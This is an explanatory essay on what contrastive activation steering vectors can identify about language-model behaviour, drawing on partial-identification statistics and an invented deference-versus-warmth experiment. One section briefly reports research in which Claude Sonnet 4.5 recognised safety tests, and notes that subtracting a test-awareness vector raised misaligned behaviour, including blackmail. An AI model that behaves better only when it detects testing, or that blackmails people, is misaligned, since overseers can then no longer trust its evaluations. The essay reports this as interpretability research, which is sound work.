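# What contrastive activation data can and cannot identify about model behaviour

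## Background: paired prompts, concept directions and partial identification

Contrastive activation methods are techniques for linking a concept, such as honesty or deference, to the internal workings of a language model. A researcher runs the model on pairs of texts that differ in the concept and averages the differences in the model's internal numbers to get a list of numbers called the concept direction. Adding this list to the model's internal numbers while it generates text often changes the output. Researchers use the technique to make models less flattering or more truthful, and they also use it as evidence about what the models represent internally.

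The second use is harder to justify than the first. If a model agrees with its users more often once a "deference" direction is added, the researcher has learned what adding that list of numbers does, but not whether deference caused the change. Economists have studied similar problems since the late 1980s, asking what one can learn from a given kind of data, however much of it one collects. They use the term "partial identification" for cases in which the answer is a range of values instead of a single one.

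### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the current lists and adds it to them, and the running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

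The activation at a given layer and token position is the list of numbers that the model computes there while processing a text. In GPT-2-XL, the list has 1,600 entries, so a ten-token prompt produces ten such lists at every layer. Each list is a point in a space with 1,600 dimensions. Subtracting one point from another gives an arrow with a length and a direction, hence the phrase "concept direction".

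These models process text from left to right, so the activation at the third token depends only on the first three tokens, while the activation at the last token can reflect the whole prompt. Researchers comparing two prompts therefore have to choose which activations to use. Some take the last token of the prompt, some take the answer, and some average over every token of a long response.

### The average difference and the steering step

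*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) used multiple-choice questions. One question concerns corrigibility, which is roughly a model's willingness to accept changes that its developers propose. In it, a developer asks whether the model consents to being changed so that it speaks with more slang. Option A is yes and option B is no. The question yields two prompts that are identical except for the final letter, which is A in one and B in the other.

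Write x⁺ for the prompt that shows the behaviour, x⁻ for its partner, and h(x) for the activation at the chosen layer and position, here the answer letter. With N such pairs, the concept direction is

v = (1/N) · Σ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]

Suppose each activation has three entries. The first pair of prompts gives activations (4, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 1), so their difference is (2, 0, −1). The second pair gives a difference of (4, 0, 1). The average difference is (3, 0, 0). The third entry's differences, −1 and 1, cancel. Averaging keeps the first entry because its differences have the same sign, whether or not the researcher intended that entry to differ.

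Steering is the reverse operation. While the model processes a new text, the researcher replaces the activation h at the chosen layer with

h + αv

and lets the remaining layers carry on from the altered numbers. The multiple α is the strength. At α = 0 nothing changes, and a negative α pushes the other way. In the toy case, an activation of (1, 2, 5) steered at strength 2 becomes (7, 2, 5). Panickssery and colleagues added the vector at every token position after the user's prompt, and kept the strength modest because large multiples degraded the quality of the text.

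The mean difference has a mathematical advantage over other summaries of the pairs. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) asked which single vector v, added to the negative activation of each pair, lands closest to the positive one, as measured by the average squared distance E‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖². This quantity is the spread of the differences around their mean, which does not depend on v, plus the squared distance from v to that mean. Setting v equal to the mean difference makes the second part zero and so minimises the total. Their tests on a Llama chat model mostly supported this choice. For corrigibility, steering with the mean difference brought 90% of held-out answers into line with the behaviour, compared with 82% for a vector taken from a trained classifier and 68% for the direction along which the differences vary most.

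The theorem holds for any set of pairs, whether or not they were chosen carefully. It guarantees the best single shift from the negative examples in that set to the positive ones, and Im and Li stress that the result depends on the dataset.

The formula also doesn't specify the layer or the strength, which researchers mostly choose by trial. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tried 22 layers and five strengths, or 110 steered runs for each behaviour and model. One behaviour they tested was sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. At the best setting, the share of sycophantic answers rose from 54% to 78% in Gemma-2-9B, from 62% to 74% in Qwen3.5-9B, and from 86% to 88% in Llama-3.1-8B. The test set had 50 questions, so the increase in Llama-3.1-8B is a single answer.

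### Where the method comes from

The method took its present form in 2023. In August, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition, which needs only one pair of prompts, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", and adding the resulting vector made the model continue "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful". In October, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) set out a wider programme in *Representation Engineering*, which separated reading a concept from a model's activations from using it to control the model. They warned that reading alone gives evidence of correlation, and that causal claims need experiments that change the activations. In December, Panickssery and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition, which replaced the single pair with hundreds. They used a large,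 varied set of pairs to reduce noise in the vector, and held everything but the answer constant to cancel "other confounding variables". Hundia and colleagues still use their formula.

### Sampling error and identification

Collecting more pairs helps only with the first of those two problems. Noise from a small set of pairs fades quickly as the set grows. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) varied the number of pairs behind each vector in two Llama 3 models and found that the steering results began to converge beyond about 100. But more pairs do not remove a confounder if every positive prompt also differs from its partner in the same second respect.

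The way prompts are built can change a steering vector's direction even when the behaviour stays the same. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven kinds of training prompt, normally using 250 pairs, and found that they produced vectors with distinct directions for the same behaviour. More pairs of each kind would make each vector's estimate more precise, but there is no reason to expect them to bring the vectors' directions closer together.

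Statisticians distinguish sampling error from identification problems. Sampling error is the uncertainty that comes from seeing only some of the cases, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Identification concerns what would remain unknown even with an unlimited sample. In an *Acceptance speech* for an economics prize, Manski (2026) said that researchers ordinarily measure and report the imprecision that disappears in large samples, but that weak data can rule out a precise answer at any sample size.

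A survey with missing answers shows the difference. Suppose that 80% of people answer a yes-or-no question and that half of those say yes. Let q be the unknown share of yes among the 20% who did not answer. The share of yes in the whole population is then

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × q = 0.4 + 0.2q

Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, the population share lies between 40% and 60%. This bound requires no assumption about the people who did not answer. Its width, 20 percentage points, equals the proportion who did not answer, and would be the same even if the pollster had approached the entire country.

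A quantity is point-identified when unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would fix it to a single value. In the example, the share of yes among those who answer is point-identified. A quantity is partially identified, or bounded, when the data and assumptions only narrow it to a range, as with the share of yes in the whole population. The identified set contains every value compatible with the data and assumptions, which here means everything from 40% to 60%. The data don't support choosing any value in this set over another, including the midpoint of 50%.

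Partial identification has older forerunners, but its modern development began with a study of homelessness. Researchers in Minneapolis interviewed homeless people in December 1985 and tried to find them again six months later. They found 64 of 106 men, and 21 of those 64 had a home. According to the BBVA Foundation's *The Frontiers of Knowledge Award goes to Charles Manski for incorporating uncertainty* (2026), the standard procedure was to assume that the people who dropped out resembled those who stayed, which would put the share with a home at 21 out of 64, or 33%. Manski, who then directed a poverty research institute in Wisconsin, doubted this assumption because the people the researchers couldn't find were probably worse off.

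Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, computed the range without assuming anything about the missing people. If none of the 42 missing men had found a home, the share of men who had was 21 out of 106, or 20%. If all of them had, it was 63 out of 106, or 59%. The researchers located 14 of the 31 women, for whom the range was 10% to 65%.

Manski's suspicion can serve as an assumption. If the missing men were no more likely to have a home than the men whom the researchers found, the upper limit drops from 59% to 33%, and the range becomes 20% to 33%. This weak assumption removes two thirds of the uncertainty. The new upper limit is the same figure that the standard procedure would have given as the answer.

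Economists had paid little attention to such ranges because, as Manski noted at the time, the conventional wisdom held that bounds were rarely informative. Sometimes they are very wide. In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) reworked a *New York Times*/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024, for which pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and 1,532 responded. By the usual method, support for Donald Trump among those who named one of the two main candidates was 54.4%, plus or minus 2.5 points. Without any assumptions about the 98.6% of voters who did not respond, it was 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. An unlimited sample with the same response rate would still have a margin of 49.3 points.

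From the responses alone, then, we know almost nothing. The usual margin of 2.5 points depends almost entirely on the assumption that people who answer the phone vote like people who don't. Dominitz and Manski also tried an intermediate assumption. If Trump's support among non-respondents was between 30% and 70%, the margin would fall to 19.7 points. Readers can then argue about whether that range is reasonable, which is more useful than arguing about whether to trust the poll. A narrower margin always requires an assumption that someone may reject. Stronger assumptions make the inference less credible, which Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, called the law of decreasing credibility.

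### An invented experiment: deference and warmth

The following experiment is fictitious. A team wants to study deference, the tendency to give way to the user's judgement. It writes several hundred paired prompts. In a typical pair, the first prompt describes the model as a friendly assistant who trusts the user to know best, and the second describes it as an assistant who checks the user's claims against the evidence. The team averages the activation differences at one layer and calls the result the deference direction. It then tests the model on questions in which the user makes a false claim, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Without steering, the model agrees with the false claim in 30% of responses. With the direction added at a fixed layer and strength, it agrees in 60%.

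The measured steering effect is therefore 30 percentage points. Collecting more responses reduces the sampling error. The 95% margin on the difference is about 4.2 points with 1,000 independent responses in each condition, and about 0.4 with 100,000. Unlimited responses would determine the effect of adding this vector, in this way, on questions of this kind exactly, so that effect is point-identified.

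The problem is the word "friendly". Throughout the set, the deferential prompts are also warmer in tone than their partners. Warmth is an off-target difference, meaning a systematic difference between the two prompts of a pair other than the named concept. Averaging cannot cancel it, so the vector may represent warmth as well as deference.

Warmth is a plausible alternative explanation for the extra agreement. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared ordinary models with versions trained to be warmer, using questions that included a user's false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. The warmer versions' error rate on these questions was 11 percentage points higher. Training changes a model more thoroughly than adding a vector does, so this figure cannot be applied to steering. But the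 result does show that a model trained to be warmer can also become more likely to agree with users' false beliefs.

The two also appear together in real steered text. Panickssery and colleagues asked a Llama 2 model about eating only dessert at every meal. With their sycophancy vector added, the model called it a great idea and gushed about delicious treats. Sycophancy remains a common test case. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reduced it both with a vector made for that purpose and with vectors for general roles such as a sceptic or a judge. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that changes in behaviour alone are not enough to show that a vector represents a particular concept.

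The invented team wants to know the concept-only effect, which is the change in agreement that would follow if deference rose and warmth stayed the same. Its data contain no responses produced under that condition. Those responses are missing in much the same way as the answers of the 42 men in Minneapolis, and a million more responses from the same steered model would not supply them.

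## Stating which effect is in question

The invented team has a result of 30 percentage points and wants to describe it in a sentence. "Deference makes the model agree with false claims" could mean several different things, and the team's runs settle only some of them. Statisticians call the exact quantity that a study wants to know the estimand, or target effect. A steering study may have any of these five in mind:

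| Target effect | The question in the invented experiment | Does running the model settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Measured steering effect | How much does adding this vector, at this layer and strength, raise agreement on these questions? | Yes, apart from sampling error |
| Share of responses that change | How many individual responses would have gone the other way without the vector? | Only to within a range, unless decoding is deterministic |
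| Concept-only effect | How much would agreement rise if deference rose and warmth stayed the same? | No |
| Effect on other prompts or strengths | What would happen with medical questions, or at half the strength? | Yes for those the team runs, otherwise no |
| Representation claim | Does the model represent deference along this direction? | No |

### The measured steering effect

In a medical trial, each patient either takes the drug or doesn't, and nobody ever sees both outcomes for the same person. Language models are easier to study. A researcher can run a model on a question, then run it on the same question again with the vector added and everything else unchanged. Write R(x, α) for the probability that the model agrees with the false claim in prompt x at strength α. The measured steering effect is the average over prompts of

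R(x, α) − R(x, 0)

Repeated runs estimate both terms, which is why this effect is point-identified.

An intervention's effect has a definite value only once the researcher says what the average covers. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, expresses the results of experiments on model internals as averages over stated distributions of inputs and interventions, and notes that changing the mix of interventions changes the claim. Suppose the deference vector raises agreement by 30 points at full strength and by 10 points at half strength. A team that tests both equally often will report 20 points, while a team that tests full strength three times as often as half strength will report 25. Both figures are correct, but they average over different mixes of strengths.

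Asiaee also warns against the common habit of checking a result repeatedly and stopping when it looks good. Ordinary confidence intervals are unreliable in this case because they assume that the researcher chose the number of runs in advance. Some intervals allow for repeated checking, but they need more runs for the same precision.

### The share of responses that change

An average rise of 30 points is compatible with different patterns in the individual responses. The vector may have turned 30% of them from disagreement to agreement and left the rest unchanged, or it may have turned 60% to agreement and 30% the other way.

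Call the share that the vector switches to agreement "on", the share that it switches to disagreement "off", and the share that agrees either way "both". The two measured rates give

both + off = 30%
both + on = 60%

Subtracting one line from the other gives on − off = 30%. Only 30% of responses agreed to begin with, so the share switched off is between 0% and 30%. The share switched on is therefore between 30% and 60%.

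Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general formula. If p₀ is the rate without the intervention and p₁ the rate with it, then

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ on ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

They show that nobody can improve on these limits without further assumptions. Their formulas also cover blame, which is the share of agreeing steered responses that would have disagreed with the user without the vector. Here that share is between half and all. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) derives the corresponding range for the share of people a treatment harms. In its example of a website test, each version of a page gets clicks from half of the users who see it. The new version may have affected nobody, or it may have made half of the users click and stopped the other half from clicking.

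With independent random sampling, running each question once with the vector and once without doesn't show how many answers the vector changed. If every question had a 30% chance of agreement without the vector and a 60% chance with it, 42% of pairs would go from disagreement to agreement (0.7 × 0.6) and 12% the other way (0.3 × 0.4), so 54% would differ. But two runs without the vector would also differ in 42% of pairs (2 × 0.3 × 0.7) by chance. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, make the same point with two identical copies of a model, which can give different answers to the same prompt.

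If we assume the vector never turns agreement into disagreement, "off" is zero and "on" is exactly 30% instead of a range. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. The overall rates cannot confirm it, but it is false if steering lowers the true agreement rate on even one question.

Kallus shows that calculating the limits within groups and then averaging them can also narrow the range. Suppose that half of the team's questions are easy, with agreement rising from 10% to 20%, and half are obscure, with agreement rising from 50% to 100%. The overall rates are still 30% and 60%. But steering cannot have switched off agreement on the obscure questions, because every steered response to them agrees. On the easy questions, it can have switched off at most 10% of responses, because only 10% agreed without steering. Overall, the share switched off is therefore at most 5%, and the share switched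 on is between 30% and 35%. A researcher who runs each question many times can treat every question as its own group, which is rarely possible with patients.

In the limiting case, deterministic decoding, the model always picks the most probable next token, so each question has exactly one response with the vector and one without. The researcher can compare them and count the changes, so the share has a single value. This fits Kallus's theorem, under which the share is identified only if, within each group, the outcome does not vary under at least one of the two conditions. But deterministic decoding also changes the behaviour under study. If the answer were a single word, and the vector raised the probability of agreeing from 30% to 60% on every question, the model would go from never agreeing to always agreeing. The count would be exact, but it would not describe how the model behaves at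 ordinary settings.

A subtler approach is to run the steered and unsteered models with the same random seeds and count the pairs of outputs that differ. When a program samples text, it uses random numbers to turn the model's probabilities into a choice of token. The seed determines those numbers, so fixing the seed fixes the text each model produces. The count is also a single value, but it depends on how the program uses its random numbers.

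Suppose again that answers are one word, and that the model agrees 30% of the time without the vector and 60% with it on every question. One program draws a number u between 0 and 1 and agrees whenever u is below the model's probability of agreeing. If the steered and unsteered models use the same u, the vector switches a response to agreement when u falls between 0.3 and 0.6, which is 30% of the time, and never switches one away from agreement. A second program follows the same rule for probabilities below one half, but for higher ones it agrees when u is above 1 minus the probability. The unsteered model then agrees when u is below 0.3, and the steered model when u is above 0.4, so the vector switches 60% of responses to agreement and 30% away from it, including every response that agreed without the vector. Nobody would write the second program for practical use, but both programs produce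 agreement at exactly the right rates, so no amount of data on those rates could distinguish them.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, state the general result that two descriptions of a model can match under every possible intervention and still differ on what would have happened to a particular text. They choose a rule called Gumbel-max, which adds a separate random number to each token's score and picks the highest total. PyTorch, a software library that many language models run on, samples this way by default. The rule tends to preserve the original choice. In an example from *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024), a model picks token A over token B when A's probability is 60%. If a change to the model raises that probability to 70%, the same random numbers produce A again. For one-word answers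 in the invented experiment, Gumbel-max would give the same shares as the first program, 30% and 0%. In longer answers, one different early token can change everything after it, so some responses may switch off even if the vector favours agreement throughout.

Ravfogel and colleagues tried their rule on 75 sentences in which GPT-2-XL had placed the Louvre in Paris. For each sentence, they inferred random numbers that could have produced it, then reused those numbers to generate a new version from a copy of the model edited to place the museum in Rome. The new version placed the museum in Rome in 54.6% of cases and in Paris in the rest. These figures are specific to Gumbel-max, which they justify partly by its long use in research on human choice.

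Shared seeds are still useful for estimating the measured steering effect. They change how responses pair up but not each model's own rates, so the average difference stays the same and often takes fewer runs to estimate. When Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared models on standard benchmarks, shared randomness cut the number of samples they needed by up to 75%.

### From control to representation

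The team's runs do not cover the other three target effects. For the concept-only effect, the team can at best calculate a range that depends on what it assumes about warmth. It can run any other prompts and strengths that it has, but for a prompt that no one has written yet, it must assume that the prompt resembles the tested ones.

The claim that the model represents deference along this direction is about how the model works, not about an amount. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers who study model internals should state such claims in the language of causal inference. They start from Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question and illustrate them with refusal. An associational question is whether certain activations go together with refusals. An interventional question is whether changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. A counterfactual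 question is which change to the activations would have made the model refuse in a particular case, such as a prompt that tricked it into a harmful answer. Evidence from one level does not justify a claim at a higher one.

These levels explain the results for the two rates. The measured steering effect is interventional, so experiments determine it. The share of responses that change is counterfactual, because it compares what the same run would produce with and without steering.

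Getting the level right isn't always enough. Joshi and colleagues define an equivalence class as a set of hypotheses that no available interaction with the model can tell apart. They compare it to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. In the invented experiment, "the vector carries deference", "the vector carries warmth" and "the vector carries some of each" all fit a rise from 30% to 60%, so they belong to one equivalence class until the team runs an experiment for which they predict different results.

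Joshi and colleagues use steering as one of their case studies. A vector reliably shifts a model towards refusal or politeness, and researchers report that the model "represents honesty" or "has a refusal variable". The experiment shows that the output changes with the steering strength α, so the vector can be used to control the model's behaviour. The researchers' wording also implies that the vector matches an internal variable the model uses to compute its answer. But the vector may mix several concepts, other vectors may work equally well, and the effect may come from a shortcut that plays no part in the model's ordinary processing. Joshi and colleagues would want to see the vector work on other kinds of text, act on a narrow part of the activations, and combine predictably with the rest of the model's computation.

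### A survey of claims

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers to find out how often a claim's wording goes beyond its method. They gave each claim one level for its method and one for its wording. Steering counted as interventional, while words such as "encodes", "represents" and "controls" counted as counterfactual. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 (53.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%) had wording above the level of their method, 76 by one level and 23 by two. The rate was about the same in abstracts (53.3%) as in the rest of the papers (52.9%), so lack of space doesn't seem to be the reason.

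The result depends heavily on which model does the scoring. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, produced the main scores under human oversight, and a fact-check against the original papers covered 43 claims. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then repeated the classification from the same instructions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.66 on the level of the method and 0.56 on the level of the wording, which is below the threshold of 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance. Agreement on the models' confidence in their own scores was 0.11. The proportion of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% to 65.6% depending on the model, and was 41.9% when Opus 4.5 repeated the classification. That spread is wider than the confidence interval, which reflects only the choice of papers, and adding more papers would not reduce it.

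The classification of words is also debatable. When the researchers stopped counting gaps that rested only on conventional phrases, such as "the circuit" for a circuit that someone had found, the proportion fell to 47.0%. Their scoring rules also treat "encodes" as a counterfactual word, but their checklist for authors lists "X encodes Y" as an associational claim. Scoring by the checklist would remove some of the gaps.

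Joshi and colleagues warn readers not to cite the figure as evidence that findings in the field are untrustworthy. That seems right, since the study did not test whether any claim was false or examine what its authors meant. It does support the weaker conclusion that about half of the claims invite a stronger reading than their methods justify, though this estimate has a wide margin of error.

### Whether success on a task is enough

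Someone who only wants a model to stop flattering people may not care which concept a vector represents. Neel Nanda and colleagues defended a version of this attitude in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. They recommend judging research by proxy tasks: measurable tasks on today's models that track progress towards a goal researchers cannot yet study directly. Their leading example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved well in safety tests partly because it could often tell that they were tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector made from a single pair of prompts, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The vector was useful even though their understanding of the model's internals was very incomplete.

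The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many simpler components, and judged them by how accurately the original activations could be rebuilt from those components. The scores improved, but it was unclear what the improvement was useful for. Practical tasks were more informative. The team had expected classifiers built on the components to generalize better to unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

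Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out other explanations that would do equally well on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They point to the same weakness of sparse autoencoders on unfamiliar data. They argue that the training data did not determine which features would carry over, and that an analysis of identification could have predicted the failure.

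Google DeepMind grants part of this, warning that researchers can end up optimising for the quirks of a proxy, as with a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions of lying. It also says that a core difficulty in steering against test awareness is checking that a change in behaviour isn't a side effect of the steering. In Anthropic's experiments, a vector's success at stopping the model from mentioning that it was being tested did not determine its other effects. Several vectors stopped these remarks completely but did not bring out the blackmail that appeared with other steering.

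The pragmatists are right about the measured steering effect. A company that wants to know whether subtracting the deference vector reduces agreement on a set of questions can run the model and count how often it agrees, without a theory of what the vector represents. Ordinary sampling theory extends the result to new questions drawn at random from the same source. In both cases, Joshi and colleagues ask for too much in their reply.

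Their case is stronger when the new prompts are of a different kind, because extending the result to them needs justification. Knowing which concept the vector carries might help, but it wouldn't be enough, since they themselves say that recovering a feature uniquely does not show that the model computes with it. Both sides recommend testing on a wider range of prompts, which is a more direct remedy.

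The share of responses that change matters less to this dispute than the rates for each question. Someone deciding whether to use a vector mostly needs to know which questions it makes worse, and those rates show that. The share becomes important when someone blames the vector for a particular response, because a vector that performs well on average may still have caused that response.

Joshi and colleagues are right about the concept-only effect and the representation claim. Task success cannot establish either, no matter how large the effect is or how often it recurs, because a vector that carried only warmth could also raise agreement from 30% to 60%.

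## What the average difference between paired prompts recovers

We can partly tell from how the invented team built its vector whether it carries deference, warmth or both, though the rise in agreement doesn't show this. If the model combines concepts by adding them, the average difference contains every concept that differs systematically between the two prompts, in proportion to how much it differs.

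### The mixture formula

Suppose that every text has some level of deference, some level of warmth, some level of formality and so on. Write these levels as a list, c, and write z for the activation. The linear assumption is that

z = Ac

where A is a grid of numbers with one column for each concept. To get the activation, multiply each column by its concept's level in the text and add up the results. Each column is therefore the direction in which the activation moves when that concept's level rises.

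Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, start from this assumption and apply it to pairs of texts. Subtracting one activation from the other gives

z⁺ − z⁻ = A(c⁺ − c⁻)

A concept that has the same level in both texts drops out. Averaging over all the pairs gives the concept direction

v = m₁a₁ + m₂a₂ + m₃a₃ + …

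where a₁ is the first concept's column and m₁ is its average shift between the two prompts. If the first concept is the target and its average shift counts as one unit, then v is the target's direction plus each off-target direction times its average shift.

Suppose that in the team's pairs, warmth rises by 0.4 units whenever deference rises by one. Then

v = deference direction + 0.4 × warmth direction

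Suppose the deference direction is (2, 0, 0), the warmth direction is (0, 5, 0) and the formality direction is (0, 0, 3). In every pair, the deferential prompt is one unit more deferential and 0.4 units warmer than its partner. It is also one unit more formal in half of the pairs and one unit less formal in the other half. The differences are then (2, 2, 3) and (2, 2, −3), and their average is (2, 2, 0). The formality differences cancel, but the warmth difference remains as the second entry.

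Formality cancels exactly here because the two halves balance. If a coin toss decided which prompt in each of N pairs was more formal, the remaining average shift would typically be about 1/√N, which is 0.05 with 400 pairs and 0.005 with 40,000. The warmth shift would be 0.4 in both cases. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) lists topic, writing style and length as differences that can enter a vector in this way, and warns that some imbalances can remain after researchers balance their data.

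Under the linear assumption, adding v at strength 1 changes the activation exactly as much as raising deference by one unit and warmth by 0.4 together. The 30-point rise in agreement is the combined effect of both increases.

### Different splits of the same vector

The team knows v but not the two directions inside it. The split above was

(2, 0, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 5, 0) = (2, 2, 0)

but this one fits equally well:

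(1, 2, 0) + 0.4 × (2.5, 0, 0) = (2, 2, 0)

Only v is known, so the equation doesn't determine the deference direction, the warmth direction or the shift of 0.4. For any vector u, adding 0.4u to the deference direction and subtracting u from the warmth direction gives the same v. Halving the length of the warmth direction and doubling the shift to 0.8 also gives the same v.

Looking at the pairs one by one doesn't help if warmth rises by 0.4 in all of them, because every difference then contains the same (2, 2). It would help if warmth rose by a full unit in 40% of the pairs and stayed level in the rest. The average would be the same, but the pairs where warmth stayed level would show deference without warmth. The theorem by Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues on recovering separate concepts requires the data to include pairs in which one concept changes and the other does not, because two concepts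 that always change together cannot be told apart.

All of this depends on the linear assumption. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues state it for the last token's activation after the final layer, where they consider the theoretical case strongest, but most steering is done in the middle layers. The assumption also requires a concept to have the same direction in every text, and there is evidence against that. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 concepts in three models, combining five pairs of instructions with 100 questions for each concept. On average, 42% of the variation in the direction of the differences came from the question and only 16% from the instruction pair. The remaining 42% came from particular combinations of the two, a share that includes anything peculiar to a single response.

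If deference has one direction for geography questions and another for medical ones, v is an average of the two, and its direction depends on how many of each the team includes. This is a second way v can be a mixture, and it would happen even if the prompts in each pair differed only in deference.

### Average, principal component or classifier

Averaging is only one way to get a direction from the pairs. Another is principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. A third is to train a classifier to tell positive activations from negative ones and use the weights it learns as the direction. In the three-entry example, all three can give different mixtures:

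| Method | What it assumes | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference | Off-target differences cancel across pairs | Deference + 0.4 × warmth |
| First principal component of the differences | The concept is what varies most | Formality alone |
| Trained classifier | The best direction for telling the classes apart is also the concept's direction | Deference + 0.1 × warmth, or deference + 1.6 × warmth |

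The principal component goes wrong because deference shifts by the same amount in every pair, while formality swings between +3 and −3. The result also depends on how the software computes the component, and *EasySteer* (2025), a steering toolkit, offers two versions. One measures both activations in a pair from their midpoint, so each difference appears once in each direction. In the example, the average squared length is then 8 along (2, 2, 0) and 9 along formality, so the principal component is formality. If the formality direction were (0, 0, 2), the values would be 8 and 4, and the method would give the same direction as the average difference. The other version analyses the differences directly. Standard principal component analysis first subtracts the average, and if the software does this, it removes (2, 2, 0) and leaves only formality, however small the swings are. A principal component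 also has no natural sign, so EasySteer flips it if the negative texts score higher than the positive ones.

Robertson and colleagues tried a related construction on eight concepts, using the direction along which the averages for different questions varied most. This direction's cosine similarity with the ordinary vector was between 0.04 and 0.12. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites.) Steering with it scored 18.8 points lower on a 100-point scale than steering with the ordinary vector.

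Braun notes that the average difference uses only the centre of each class. A classifier also takes into account how much each entry varies within the classes. If the entries vary independently and follow bell curves with the same spread in both classes, the ideal classifier divides each entry of the average difference by its variance. Suppose the first entry has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 4, perhaps because the prompts in each class differ widely in warmth. The classifier's direction is then (2, 0.5, 0), or deference plus 0.1 × warmth. If the variances are swapped, it is (0.5, 2, 0), which points the same way as deference plus 1.6 × warmth. The classifier gives more weight to whichever concept separates the classes more reliably, which may not be the intended one.

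The average difference and a logistic regression classifier give similar directions when the classes are easy to separate. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the two methods in a Llama and a Qwen model. For compassion, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where the honest and dishonest activations overlapped more.

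Steering results can't show which method isolates the concept best. When Im and Li tested seven behaviours with multiple-choice questions, the average difference gave the highest accuracy on all seven. When GPT-4 rated free-form answers instead, the average difference came first on four behaviours and the classifier on three. On corrigibility, the gap in ratings between adding and subtracting the vector was 7.6 points for the classifier and 2.3 for the average difference. A vector that contains both deference and warmth may well raise agreement more than pure deference would, so a high score could mean that the vector contains more than the intended concept.

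### Which token the activation comes from

The formula applies to one token position at a time, and different concepts may shift at different positions. Using the last token of the prompt assumes that whether the reply will be deferential is already determined before the model writes anything. Using the answer letter of a multiple-choice question assumes that the letter reflects the behaviour, and the activations also encode the letter itself. The letter's effect averages out if the deferential answer is A in half of the pairs and B in the other half, but it remains in the vector if the deferential answer is always A. Averaging over a whole response includes everything about how the response is written, such as its tone and length.

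Researchers often compare harmful requests with harmless ones, but these pairs usually differ in refusal as well as harmfulness, because models tend to refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* therefore also examined harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the few formatting tokens that follow the request, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. The same prompts therefore yield a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second.

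Small changes in token position also affect how well steering works. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) kept the data and the extraction method fixed and changed only the token. Steering towards moods succeeded about 73% of the time with the marker that opens a header in the chat template, and 99% with the marker that closes it. For switching between languages, *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) got better results from averaging over all tokens than from using the last token alone, which it describes as sensitive to punctuation and position.

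Robertson and colleagues steer with activations averaged over the response, which work better, and use activations at the last prompt token to choose promising layers. For 21 of 60 combinations of concept and model, there was little agreement between the two kinds of activation on which layers had consistent directions, with a correlation below 0.2.

### Function vectors and concept vectors

Question format can change what a vector contains even when the concept stays the same. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) studied seven relations between words, such as antonym, synonym and singular to plural, in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language (usually French), and multiple-choice questions in English. Every prompt gave a few example pairs, such as "hot" and "cold", and then the first word of a new pair for the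 model to complete. The study ran 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, 1,050 in total, on four Llama and Qwen models.

Function vectors and concept vectors are both sums of the outputs of top-ranked attention heads, the components of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. For function vectors, the researchers ranked heads by their causal effect on correct answers. They scrambled the examples in a prompt so that the relation disappeared, inserted one head's average output from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. For concept vectors, they ranked heads by how similar their outputs were when two prompts shared a relation, whatever the format.

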